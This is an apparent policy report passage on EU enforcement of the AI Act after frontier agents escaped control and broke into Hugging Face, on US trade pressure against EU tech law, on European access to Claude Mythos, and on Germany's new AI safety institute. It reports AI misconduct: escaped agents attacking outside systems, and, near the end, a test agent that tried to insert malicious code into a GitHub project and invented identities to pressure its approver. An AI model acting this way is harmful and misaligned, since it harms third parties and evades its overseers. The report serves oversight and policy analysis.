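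The companies' best defence is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has said that the more capable of the models involved was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Some lawyers conclude that the law does not cover such a test, whatever the model did during it.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the rules differently. The Commission will not apply them to the testing itself, but it considers the Act applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, because a test that breaks into someone else's computers is no longer only a test. The legal argument is weaker, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market,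 and a break-in would be an unusual way to do that.

Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 supports this approach because it obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models, so the Commission could argue that they neglected this duty for models already on the market. That argument would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, than for an unreleased prototype.

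Fining the companies is also difficult because the break-ins they disclosed in July happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied for almost a year when the break-ins happened, but a fine would probably be easier to defend if the Commission could show that the failings continued after 2 August.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU's rules will be weakest where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. The Commission's broader reading would close that gap but would create some uncertainty for every laboratory that tests dangerous abilities, as regulators want laboratories to do.

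### Are the two sides converging?

At a conference in June 2026, Joseph Dunne, a professor at George Washington University, argued that Europe and America had started from the same concerns about safety, trust and competition. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he finds that the EU's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST now have much in common, and that American states have begun to legislate in a similar way to Europe.

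EU and California law both now require companies that train frontier models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. Illinois goes further than the EU's AI Act in one respect, by requiring an annual independent audit.

The rules are much less similar once something has gone wrong. From 2 August the Commission could demand documents about the incidents and access to the models. California could wait for a short report, but its law may not have required one. A definition of "critical safety incident" that mostly applies only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage also serves a different purpose from one meant to give early warning.

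The EU and some American states are converging in their rules for frontier AI developers, while the federal government has been trying to override those states' laws. The FRONTIER Act could change this. If it passed with its requirements for audits and incident reports, and overrode only weaker state laws, the United States would have a national law similar to the EU's for the first time. If it barred stricter state rules but its own requirements were dropped in negotiation, American and European rules would be further apart than they are today.

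The resemblance may exist because legislators in Sacramento and Brussels were dealing with the same few companies, and it does not mean that America is copying Brussels. Dunne thinks it unlikely that the AI Act will become a global model as the EU's data protection law did, and Andreas Jungherr joked at the same event that the idea was always "Brussels fan fiction".

Similar rules would still make it easier to cooperate. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. If the EU and the United States trusted each other enough to sign one, a report that OpenAI files in Brussels could reach American officials who had no power to demand it. There are obstacles to sharing in the other direction, because some US state laws restrict what officials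 may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models.

### German interests in limiting frontier models

The incidents also revived calls to slow down frontier development. In mid-September the heads of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Schulzki-Haddouti (2026) reported in *Wie KI-Kontrolle den europäischen Mittelstand treffen könnte*, an article in the German engineers' newspaper VDI nachrichten, that such calls also worried European companies, though for quite different reasons.

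The *Mittelstand* might be nervous about a limit on training even though most of these firms do not build frontier models and would not be bound by it directly. A machine maker that has built its customer service or design software around an American model depends on its supplier being allowed to keep selling and improving that model. Access can end suddenly, as it had just done for eighteen days in June under the export directive.

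Firms that adapt a model for their own purposes also worry that the law might treat them as its developer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any medium-sized German firms will come near that threshold with a frontier model. New controls are more likely to affect these firms through higher prices, delayed releases or extra questions from suppliers.

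The German government's demands on the AI Act have concerned deadlines, double regulation and the test for systemic risk, and none would cap how capable a model may become. A cap would mostly restrain American and Chinese laboratories and might give European ones time to catch up, but it would also hold back tools that the government's task force wants most German companies to be using by 2030. Germany could not impose a cap alone. It would need a majority in Brussels for a European rule, and the US government's help to restrain work inside American companies' laboratories.

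## American pressure on European technology law

The Trump administration wants the EU to loosen its technology laws, and since 2025 it has tied that demand to tariffs. Its main targets are the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which deal mostly with online platforms. In 2026 the EU loosened a different law, the AI Act. European industry's own demands explain most of that change better than American pressure does.

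The DSA requires platforms to act against illegal content and explain how they moderate and recommend posts. It also bans advertising aimed at children (Fortune, 2025). The DMA applies only to a few very large "gatekeepers". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted rules that apply in advance because it had found antitrust cases too slow.

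### From Vance's speech to the trade deal

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained that the Digital Services Act (DSA) made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, cost smaller firms so much that some blocked European users.

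Vance offered other countries partnership and invited them to follow the American model if it suited them. But he said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, combining deregulation at home with a push for AI exports. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, reports that Meta's head of government affairs, Joel Kaplan, contrasted Trump's approach with the EU's "self-defeating" one. The same month, Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland.

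The United States and the EU set out the terms of their trade deal on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The United States capped tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent. The EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

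Both sides also committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", but the statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. The EU's specific digital promises were to impose no customs duties on electronic transmissions and no network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge services such as YouTube and Netflix. The statement is much more precise on other subjects. For example, the EU agreed to propose changes to its directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, so although American negotiators obtained no promises about the AI Act, they could evidently obtain them about a particular EU law.

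### Steel in exchange for digital rules

The deal left out steel and aluminium, on which the United States had charged tariffs of 50 percent since June 2025. Within weeks, Trump threatened new tariffs over digital rules, a move the Commission's chief spokesperson called "extraordinary and unexpected", according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on a visit to Brussels on 24 November that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, the two sides would come up with "a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, replied the same day that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation".

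In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's X for breaking the DSA's rules on advertising transparency and user verification. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named DHL, SAP and Mistral, according to TecnoAndroid's *Le multe del DSA hanno irrigidito il confronto tra USA e UE*. LexisNexis also lists Siemens.

The threats continued through 2026, although the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February. *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that in April the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, agreed to a "digital dialogue" but ruled out concessions on legislation. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day, Trump announced that he would open an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows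 tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said real dialogue required "a ceasefire", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

In October the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned of "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology companies. That month the Commission told member states that Washington would keep its steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

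The latest tariff proposal has a different official reason. On 25 November 2026, USTR found that the EU and 13 other economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that USTR proposed a rate of up to 15 percent for EU goods, in line with the Turnberry deal, or 20 percent if consultations or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory. The EU has committed to addressing "digital trade barriers", so Washington could try to use the threat of the higher rate to press for changes to digital law. The Commission rejected the finding and insisted on the 15 percent ceiling.

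### The entry bans of December 2025

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Two others, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, run HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against online abuse. The remaining two lead groups that oppose online hate and disinformation.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the five had led efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor" views they opposed, according to DW. The State Department relied on an immigration law that excludes people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship* (2025) explains. HateAid reports that Ballon had lost a valid travel authorisation shortly beforehand.

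The State Department objected to HateAid's role as a "trusted flagger" under the DSA. Platforms must prioritise reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers but decide for themselves whether to remove a post. Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the ban "an act of repression". According to PBS, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the DSA had no reach outside Europe and did not concern the United States. His reply is legally strong, but a platform may remove posts for Americans as well if it finds it cheaper to apply one moderation policy everywhere.

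Tariffs put pressure on governments, whereas the entry bans punish private citizens for using a law their elected representatives passed. The bans could deter other organisations from becoming trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), even if the EU never amends it.

### The American complaint and the European reply

American officials argue that EU technology law falls mostly on American companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are gatekeepers under the DMA. David Sacks, a White House official, called the DSA a "digital speed trap" for fining American companies and compared it to a tariff (The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026)). If he is right, American trade barriers are a response to a European one.

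Puzder has asked whether the EU is trying to promote competition or to collect money from American companies. Benjamin Haddad, a French minister, gave some support to the second view in September 2026, when he called €4.6 billion in fines on Google "a new revenue source" that should lower member states' payments to the EU (Evans, 2026, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of ‘Devastating’ Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*).

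Some other American objections do not depend on who pays, and a European company could make them too. Greer says that the DMA endangers users' privacy and security and amounts to "de facto forced technology transfer". Critics of the DSA think it gives governments too much power to decide what speech is illegal.

The Commission answers that its rules apply to everyone equally. In Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025), Šefčovič calls them democratically adopted. Equally worded rules can still target foreign companies if legislators choose size thresholds that affect mainly them. But because most of the largest platforms are American, size thresholds would affect mainly American companies even if nobody intended it. The best test would be whether the EU spares European platforms of the same size and conduct, but there are hardly any to compare.

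The charge of discrimination is weaker against the AI Act. Its high-risk duties apply to a German maker of recruitment software as much as to an American one. Its rules for the most powerful models fall mainly on American developers, but the French company Mistral has signed the Code of Practice too.

### What Germany has at stake

Germany has more to lose from a tariff war than most EU countries because it exports so many cars and machines. The joint statement lowered the American tariff on European cars to 15 percent, on condition that the EU formally proposed its own tariff cuts. If USTR's alternative rate applied to German machines, the duty on a €1 million machine would rise from €150,000 to €200,000.

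From August 2025, the United States also applied its metal tariffs to the metal in 407 kinds of finished product, from motorcycles to refrigerators, according to SteelRadar. A German manufacturer can therefore be harmed by a dispute about Google's search results, even though the DMA places no obligations on it.

The threat against service companies was also aimed partly at Germany, since DHL, SAP and Siemens are all German. Siemens was then asking the EU to take machinery out of the AI Act, so the United States was threatening a company that shared its view that the EU regulates AI too heavily.

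The German government has been cautious in the debate on a European digital tax, which Macron favoured at the Berlin summit of November 2025. A year later the president of the European Council, António Costa, revived the idea to help finance the EU's next long-term budget. The tax would apply to companies, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, with worldwide revenue above €750 million, including at least €50 million in Europe.

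France, Italy, Spain and Denmark supported an EU digital tax. Diplomats counted Germany among the countries with reservations, but an internal German note said the government would examine the proposal with an open mind, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026). Berlin wanted to know whether the money would arrive in time for the budget and how the tax would fit into the international context. The US State Department had already declared its opposition. Germany did not refuse outright, though it could have ended the discussion by doing so because the tax needs unanimity.

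### Did the pressure weaken the AI Act?

The table sets American pressure beside European demands and decisions on AI law.

| Period | American pressure | European demands and decisions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | None of this kind | Germany, France and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models |
| February to August 2025 | Vance's speech; metal tariffs; trade deal | Bitkom asks for lighter treatment of AI in products; duties for general-purpose models begin on schedule |
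| October and November 2025 | Lutnick offers a steel deal on 24 November | Germany asks for delays on 23 October; the Commission proposes the Omnibus on 19 November |
| December 2025 | Threats against service companies; entry bans | Member states and Parliament consider the Omnibus |
| March to May 2026 | Demands on the DSA and DMA continue | Merz campaigns for industrial AI; negotiators agree on the Omnibus on 7 May |
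| July and August 2026 | Trump announces an investigation of EU fines | The Omnibus takes effect; the Commission begins enforcing the rules for general-purpose models |

Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the offer cannot have caused the proposal. Vance's speech and the trade talks came early enough to have contributed. However, European resistance to the AI Act began well before Trump returned to office, and in 2024 the Draghi report on European competitiveness described regulation as a significant obstacle for AI, as GMF notes.

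Judging by its content, which is better evidence than the dates, the Omnibus was probably not designed as a concession to Washington. Washington kept asking for changes to the DSA and DMA, but the Omnibus mainly eased the duties for machinery and other high-risk systems. It left the duties for frontier models largely intact, although American developers bear most of them, and it added a ban in response to an American chatbot.

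The timing of Merz's campaign is weak evidence for the same conclusion. He increased his demands in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court took away Trump's broadest tariff power. The evidence is weak because the administration imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff and the metal tariffs stayed in place.

American pressure may still have helped indirectly. Governments that feared a trade war had another reason to accept simpler rules, and American suppliers of high-risk systems also benefit from the later deadlines. European and American lobbying also overlap. The 11 associations that opposed the digital tax included CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology groups. Requests from "European industry" can therefore reflect American interests, although this is a poor explanation of the machinery exemption, which German manufacturers sought for their own products.

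Internal Commission records could help distinguish between the two explanations. American pressure would be the likely cause if officials added a delay or exemption to a draft after meeting with the US government, and no European company or government had asked for it. It would not be the likely cause if the drafts followed the German paper and the industry associations' requests.

The Commission is considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents, and USTR's hearings on the new tariffs begin on 25 January 2027. If the Commission dropped the matter after a tariff threat, without a new legal or factual reason, that would be much stronger evidence of American influence over the AI Act than anything in the Omnibus.

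The record on platform law is mixed. Corlin and Tadeo reported in April that the EU had begun to stress cooperation rather than fines, which may have been a response to American pressure. But the EU fined Google three months later. The EU's promise not to introduce network fees remains the clearest digital concession the United States has obtained in writing.

### European influence on American companies and lawmakers

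The EU influences American companies mainly through access to its market of 450 million consumers. Steptoe, a law firm, argues that this leads large technology companies to align their practices worldwide with EU standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice while the US government was attacking European regulation. GMF notes that American companies already cooperate with EU enforcement on matters such as data portability. Meta refused to sign the Code, which shows that market access does not lead every company to do more than the law requires.

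European influence on American legislators is harder to show. GMF reports that Fiefia and the two Democratic state lawmakers who travelled with him to Paris and Brussels were interested in new AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic, but it does not name any American bill that copied a European provision.

Some federal policy also resembles EU law. In *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, Alondra Nelson, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, points to Trump administration guidance that requires extra safeguards when federal agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as identifying people biometrically in public places. Nelson thinks this follows the spirit of the EU's bans. But the guidance requires safeguards for some uses that the EU largely forbids. The idea also need not have come from the EU, since Nelson had led work on an American "Blueprint for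 an AI Bill of Rights".

CEPA finds European ideas even in Trump's AI Action Plan, including regulatory sandboxes and rapid adoption of AI in public services. Europe had sandboxes first, but that does not prove the White House borrowed them.

GMF wants European and American state legislators to start a regular dialogue on children's safety and on uses of AI that both sides consider unacceptable. This might be easier for them than for their governments. Šefčovič told Euronews that the Trump administration did not seem interested in a formal structure for talks. The administration has also shown little interest in reviving the Trade and Technology Council, the forum for such disputes under Biden.

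## European access to Claude Mythos and Germany's new AI safety institute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find security flaws in software better than most people, and gave access only to organisations it chose. The British government's testers soon had access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received a later version only in September, and its German counterpart, the BSI, had still not tested the model in late October. By then Germany had launched its own institute to assess advanced models, without announcing any staff or budget for it at the time.

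### A model for invited users

A flaw in an operating system can let an attacker into every computer that runs it. A model that finds such flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether that is the software's makers or criminals. ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected attackers to have similar tools fairly soon, so it set up a programme called Project Glasswing to let selected companies find and repair flaws in their own software before then.

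The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, drawing on Politico's reporting, reports that 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, were in the inner circle given Claude Mythos. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received the model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had it by June.

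Most European authorities had little contact with Anthropic. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only the BSI confirmed being in talks. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the developers had explained in person how Mythos worked, but her agency had not been able to test it. She expected upheaval in how people find and handle security flaws, and thought that classic unknown flaws might eventually disappear. She also wondered whether such powerful tools would be available on the open market, and for how long, which raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

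The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own assessment of Mythos the Monday after Anthropic's announcement. The institute found a significant leap over earlier models but could not say with certainty whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Such findings help anyone deciding how urgently to strengthen a power grid's defences, and officials cannot establish them by talking to the developer.

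Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models. He favoured a German institute as a remedy, and KIRA's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *AI Security Institute* (2025), shows that it was already campaigning for one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more troubled that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks, and he wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had advised on the EU's Code of Practice, called for rules on disclosure and oversight.

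Bengio's objection applies to Britain as well. Its institute could test Mythos because Anthropic agreed, and it could not have insisted.

The EU had a law for models like Mythos, but Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, thought the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The Decoder points out that under EU guidelines, a developer's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission said at the time that it was examining the legal implications.

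In May, Plattner told German members of parliament behind closed doors that neither EU nor national authorities had tested Mythos. The BSI had to rely on British and American counterparts that had access, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report. Such help is limited because British testers have little reason to try the model on software that only German authorities or factories use, and they decide how much to pass on.

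Thirty members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in a letter that month for a European plan against AI-assisted hacking. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had said in April that Europe should build its own AI-based defences to avoid depending on companies such as Anthropic.

### From offer to access

After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos in late May, about seven weeks after announcing the model. Months of argument followed over the type and extent of that access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

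The US export order of 12 June complicated the talks. Constantin reports that some early American users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA was shut out. Washington later eased its restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could get access to Mythos.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic had released to approved partners in June. The American order explains only part of the delay, because seven weeks had passed before Anthropic made its offer, and the two sides had begun to argue about terms before Washington intervened. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". By then the Commission had also had the power to enforce the AI Act for five weeks, which may have strengthened its position.

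Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Business Standard cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the British institute did not get it either. An agency that tests the previous version can still learn a good deal about what attackers may soon be able to do, but it has to guess what the newest version adds.

ENISA had less trouble getting access to OpenAI's models. It had already received the latest ones, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). So the US government was not keeping every American frontier model from European testers, and the companies' own decisions also affected access.

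ENISA's access did not directly help Germany's own testers. In late October, the German government told parliament that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run its own tests, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

### Why Britain got in first

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public release. A developer that gives such testers access may learn about dangers its own staff missed. The BSI's AI site in Saarbrücken had only about 30 employees in November 2025, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a presentation by an agency official (Kühn, 2025). One of the site's two units worked on the security of AI, while the other developed assessment methods and supported digital consumer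 protection.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees and a safety unit, so headcount cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, the office had vacant leadership posts and rigid pay scales, and it hired so slowly that candidates took other jobs. The British institute, by contrast, can pay more than standard public-sector rates.

Britain also began early, founding the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 and signing a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos. Anthropic was willing to deal with Europe too, since it had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Decoder's explanation is that Europe lacked a counterpart with the same technical ability.

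The American government's influence over foreign access to models became obvious in June. An export order can stop a company from sharing a model with foreign testers, however good they are. It is unclear whether Washington also had a part in withholding Mythos 5.1. But if the report about Britain is right, even an experienced institute on good terms with the developer can lose access to the latest version. A well-staffed German institute would improve Germany's chances of testing such models but would not guarantee access.

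### AISI Deutschland

In May 2024, long before Mythos, Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul that promised support for AI safety institutes. Its National Security Council decided to establish a German institute more than two years later, on 8 June 2026, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, an analysis for the research organisation Institute for Law & AI.

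Mythos made the plan urgent. The day after the decision, Wildberger said that world-class experts should quickly test new models like Mythos and advise the government, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that the government used the British institute as a template.

AISI Deutschland officially began work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institute with a core at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, so the interior and digital ministries share responsibility. It assesses the risks and opportunities of AI models for Germany, advises the government and is meant to make the country more resilient. dpa-AFX reports that it also has a mandate to cooperate with "European and transatlantic partners" and to work towards common international standards. The digital ministry said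 exchanges were under way with partners such as France, the United Kingdom and the EU's AI Office, but it named no American body.

The government stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) calls it a "think and do tank".

The BSI is responsible for security, which means protecting AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency is responsible for safety, which dpa-AFX says concerns unintended failures, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical AI overlooking a tumour. In June, dpa had described safety in much graver terms, as ensuring that models do not become dangerous to humanity.

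Agents that escape their developers' control fall within both fields. In the Hugging Face break-in, which the BSI has since examined, unintended behaviour led to a cyberattack. According to Invest in Berlin, the two agencies are looking at cyber risks and loss of control together. That makes sense, but somebody will have to decide which agency leads in an urgent case.

Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany needs its own institute alongside the EU's AI Office because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the EU market, not by the exposure of a single country. For example, a model that was very good at attacking software used only by German local authorities could concern the German government far more than EU officials.

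### Scope, pay, legal form and location

The National Security Council was mainly concerned with cybersecurity. The digital ministry wants the institute to cover more subjects in a later phase, but there is disagreement about how broad its work should be. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

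Other proposals fall between the two and would have the institute study whether models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether humans could lose control of the models. Pralle and colleagues think the institute should study specialised models as well as general-purpose ones, since a model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that too wide a definition could overstretch the institute.

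The scope of information sharing affects whether companies will cooperate. If the institute finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model, the Federal Network Agency, as Germany's main AI supervisor, could ask the Commission to use its powers against the developer if the agency's own supervision required this. A developer who foresees that may refuse the test. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing confidential about a particular developer.

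Wählisch worries about what happens if the institute finds a serious threat. He wants the government to settle which authority can demand corrections, when the institute must involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and when to tell the public. Otherwise, good research might not lead to any action. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because secrecy encourages developers to hand over models but can leave a known danger in place. The government could reduce the conflict by publishing a short list of dangers that the institute must always report, so developers would know the terms before agreeing to a test.

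Pay is a more practical obstacle. German law generally prohibits bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, and few leading AI researchers would accept such a salary. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a statutory exemption. It also recommends giving the digital ministry clear overall control so that the institute can make decisions quickly, but the government has divided responsibility between two ministries.

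Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky research projects. The law on SPRIND lets it decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30 percent of its annual federal allocation into later years and move that money between projects. This flexibility would suit an institute whose priorities can change within weeks when a new model appears.

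A company of this kind would still answer to the government, which would appoint its director and could give it instructions. The legal form alone would not give it the exemptions, which parliament would have to grant in a separate law, as it did for SPRIND. A public authority might be able to get similar freedoms. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term structure.

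Berlin is the institute's location only for the first phase. Saarland and Bavaria campaigned to host the institute, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland offered to help with the rent and pointed to its university, research centres and local offices of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. Its economy minister has said the state will try again in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because the institute's main task is to advise ministries, sometimes at short notice and on classified matters. Germany often places federal bodies outside the capital to support other regions, which is a legitimate aim but has little to do with testing AI.

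### Staff, money and first work

The government did not announce the institute's budget or number of posts at the launch, and the two ministries did not answer an inquiry about them, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Bitkom has asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The lowest proposal that Pralle and colleagues cite is €60 million a year.

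The draft federal budget for 2027 raises the BSI's specialist administrative spending by €58.4 million to €153.7 million, and its spending on IT equipment and software by €50.6 million to €93.9 million. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) takes the first increase as a sign of the agency's growing tasks. Some of this money may benefit AISI Deutschland, but the BSI has many other duties.

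AI spending is difficult to trace in the German budget. Only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section clearly concern AI, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. Stephanie Gast Zepeda of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation says in the article that parliament and the public cannot see how much the federal government invests in AI or whether the spending is effective. The government has also announced up to €250 million for "secure and sovereign" AI, but this money is for a framework contract on AI platform services, not the institute.

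The institute's core was working in early August, before the official launch. On 27 October the government said it was expanding its ability to analyse advanced models independently and saw a need for more research on their safety, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). As examples of recent work, it said the BSI had looked into the Hugging Face attack and was talking to Anthropic. The government had no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI.

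Plattner had become more critical of the companies by then. In October she told *Der Spiegel* that all the large AI developers, American and Chinese, paid far too little attention to security. Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she wanted rules that went beyond voluntary commitments and a body to check whether companies followed them. AISI Deutschland cannot be that body while it remains a purely scientific partner. Her remarks may make developers wonder how long the BSI will want to keep the institute purely scientific.

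The Greens also want a stronger institute. On 13 November the Bundestag debated their motion to turn AISI Deutschland into a capable, independent testing body, expand the BSI and introduce binding safety requirements for autonomous AI. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) records that the motion went to committee. The Greens are in opposition, so the motion has little chance unless the coalition takes up parts of it.

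### The British and American institutes

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The British budget in the table comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, and the American budget comes from Almeida's *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (2026).

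| | AISI Deutschland | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Began work in August 2026 | Began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce | US AI Safety Institute until 2025 |
| Annual budget | Not announced at launch | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Emphasis | Risks and opportunities of advanced models; advice to government | Technical tests of frontier models, some before release | National security, innovation and American competitiveness |

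CAISI's small budget shows that a government's access to models depends on more than money. The US government has jurisdiction over the companies that build most frontier models, can regulate their exports, and is a large customer. Germany has none of these advantages and would have to persuade developers to give it access through the quality of its testers. That is a good reason to copy the British institute rather than the American one, as Bitkom recommends.

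Besides testing models, CAISI started an initiative in February 2026 on standards for AI agents, covering their security, their identity and how well they work together. AISI Deutschland also has a mandate to work on common standards, so the two could cooperate on this even if the US government did not share access to the newest models.

The 2025 name change came with a new mission. Wählisch takes this as a warning that a new government can quickly change such an institute's purpose, which risks it studies and how it deals with companies. He recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Germany's institute faces the same danger, since it has no dedicated law and its remit already combines AI's risks with its opportunities.

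Testing AI agents can itself be risky. In July 2026, agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute's own team discovered the behaviour, published an account and set out to change its procedures. Wählisch concludes that AISI Deutschland needs strict limits on outside connections, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. A German test that attacked outside computers would be especially awkward for the BSI, which is responsible for preventing such attacks.

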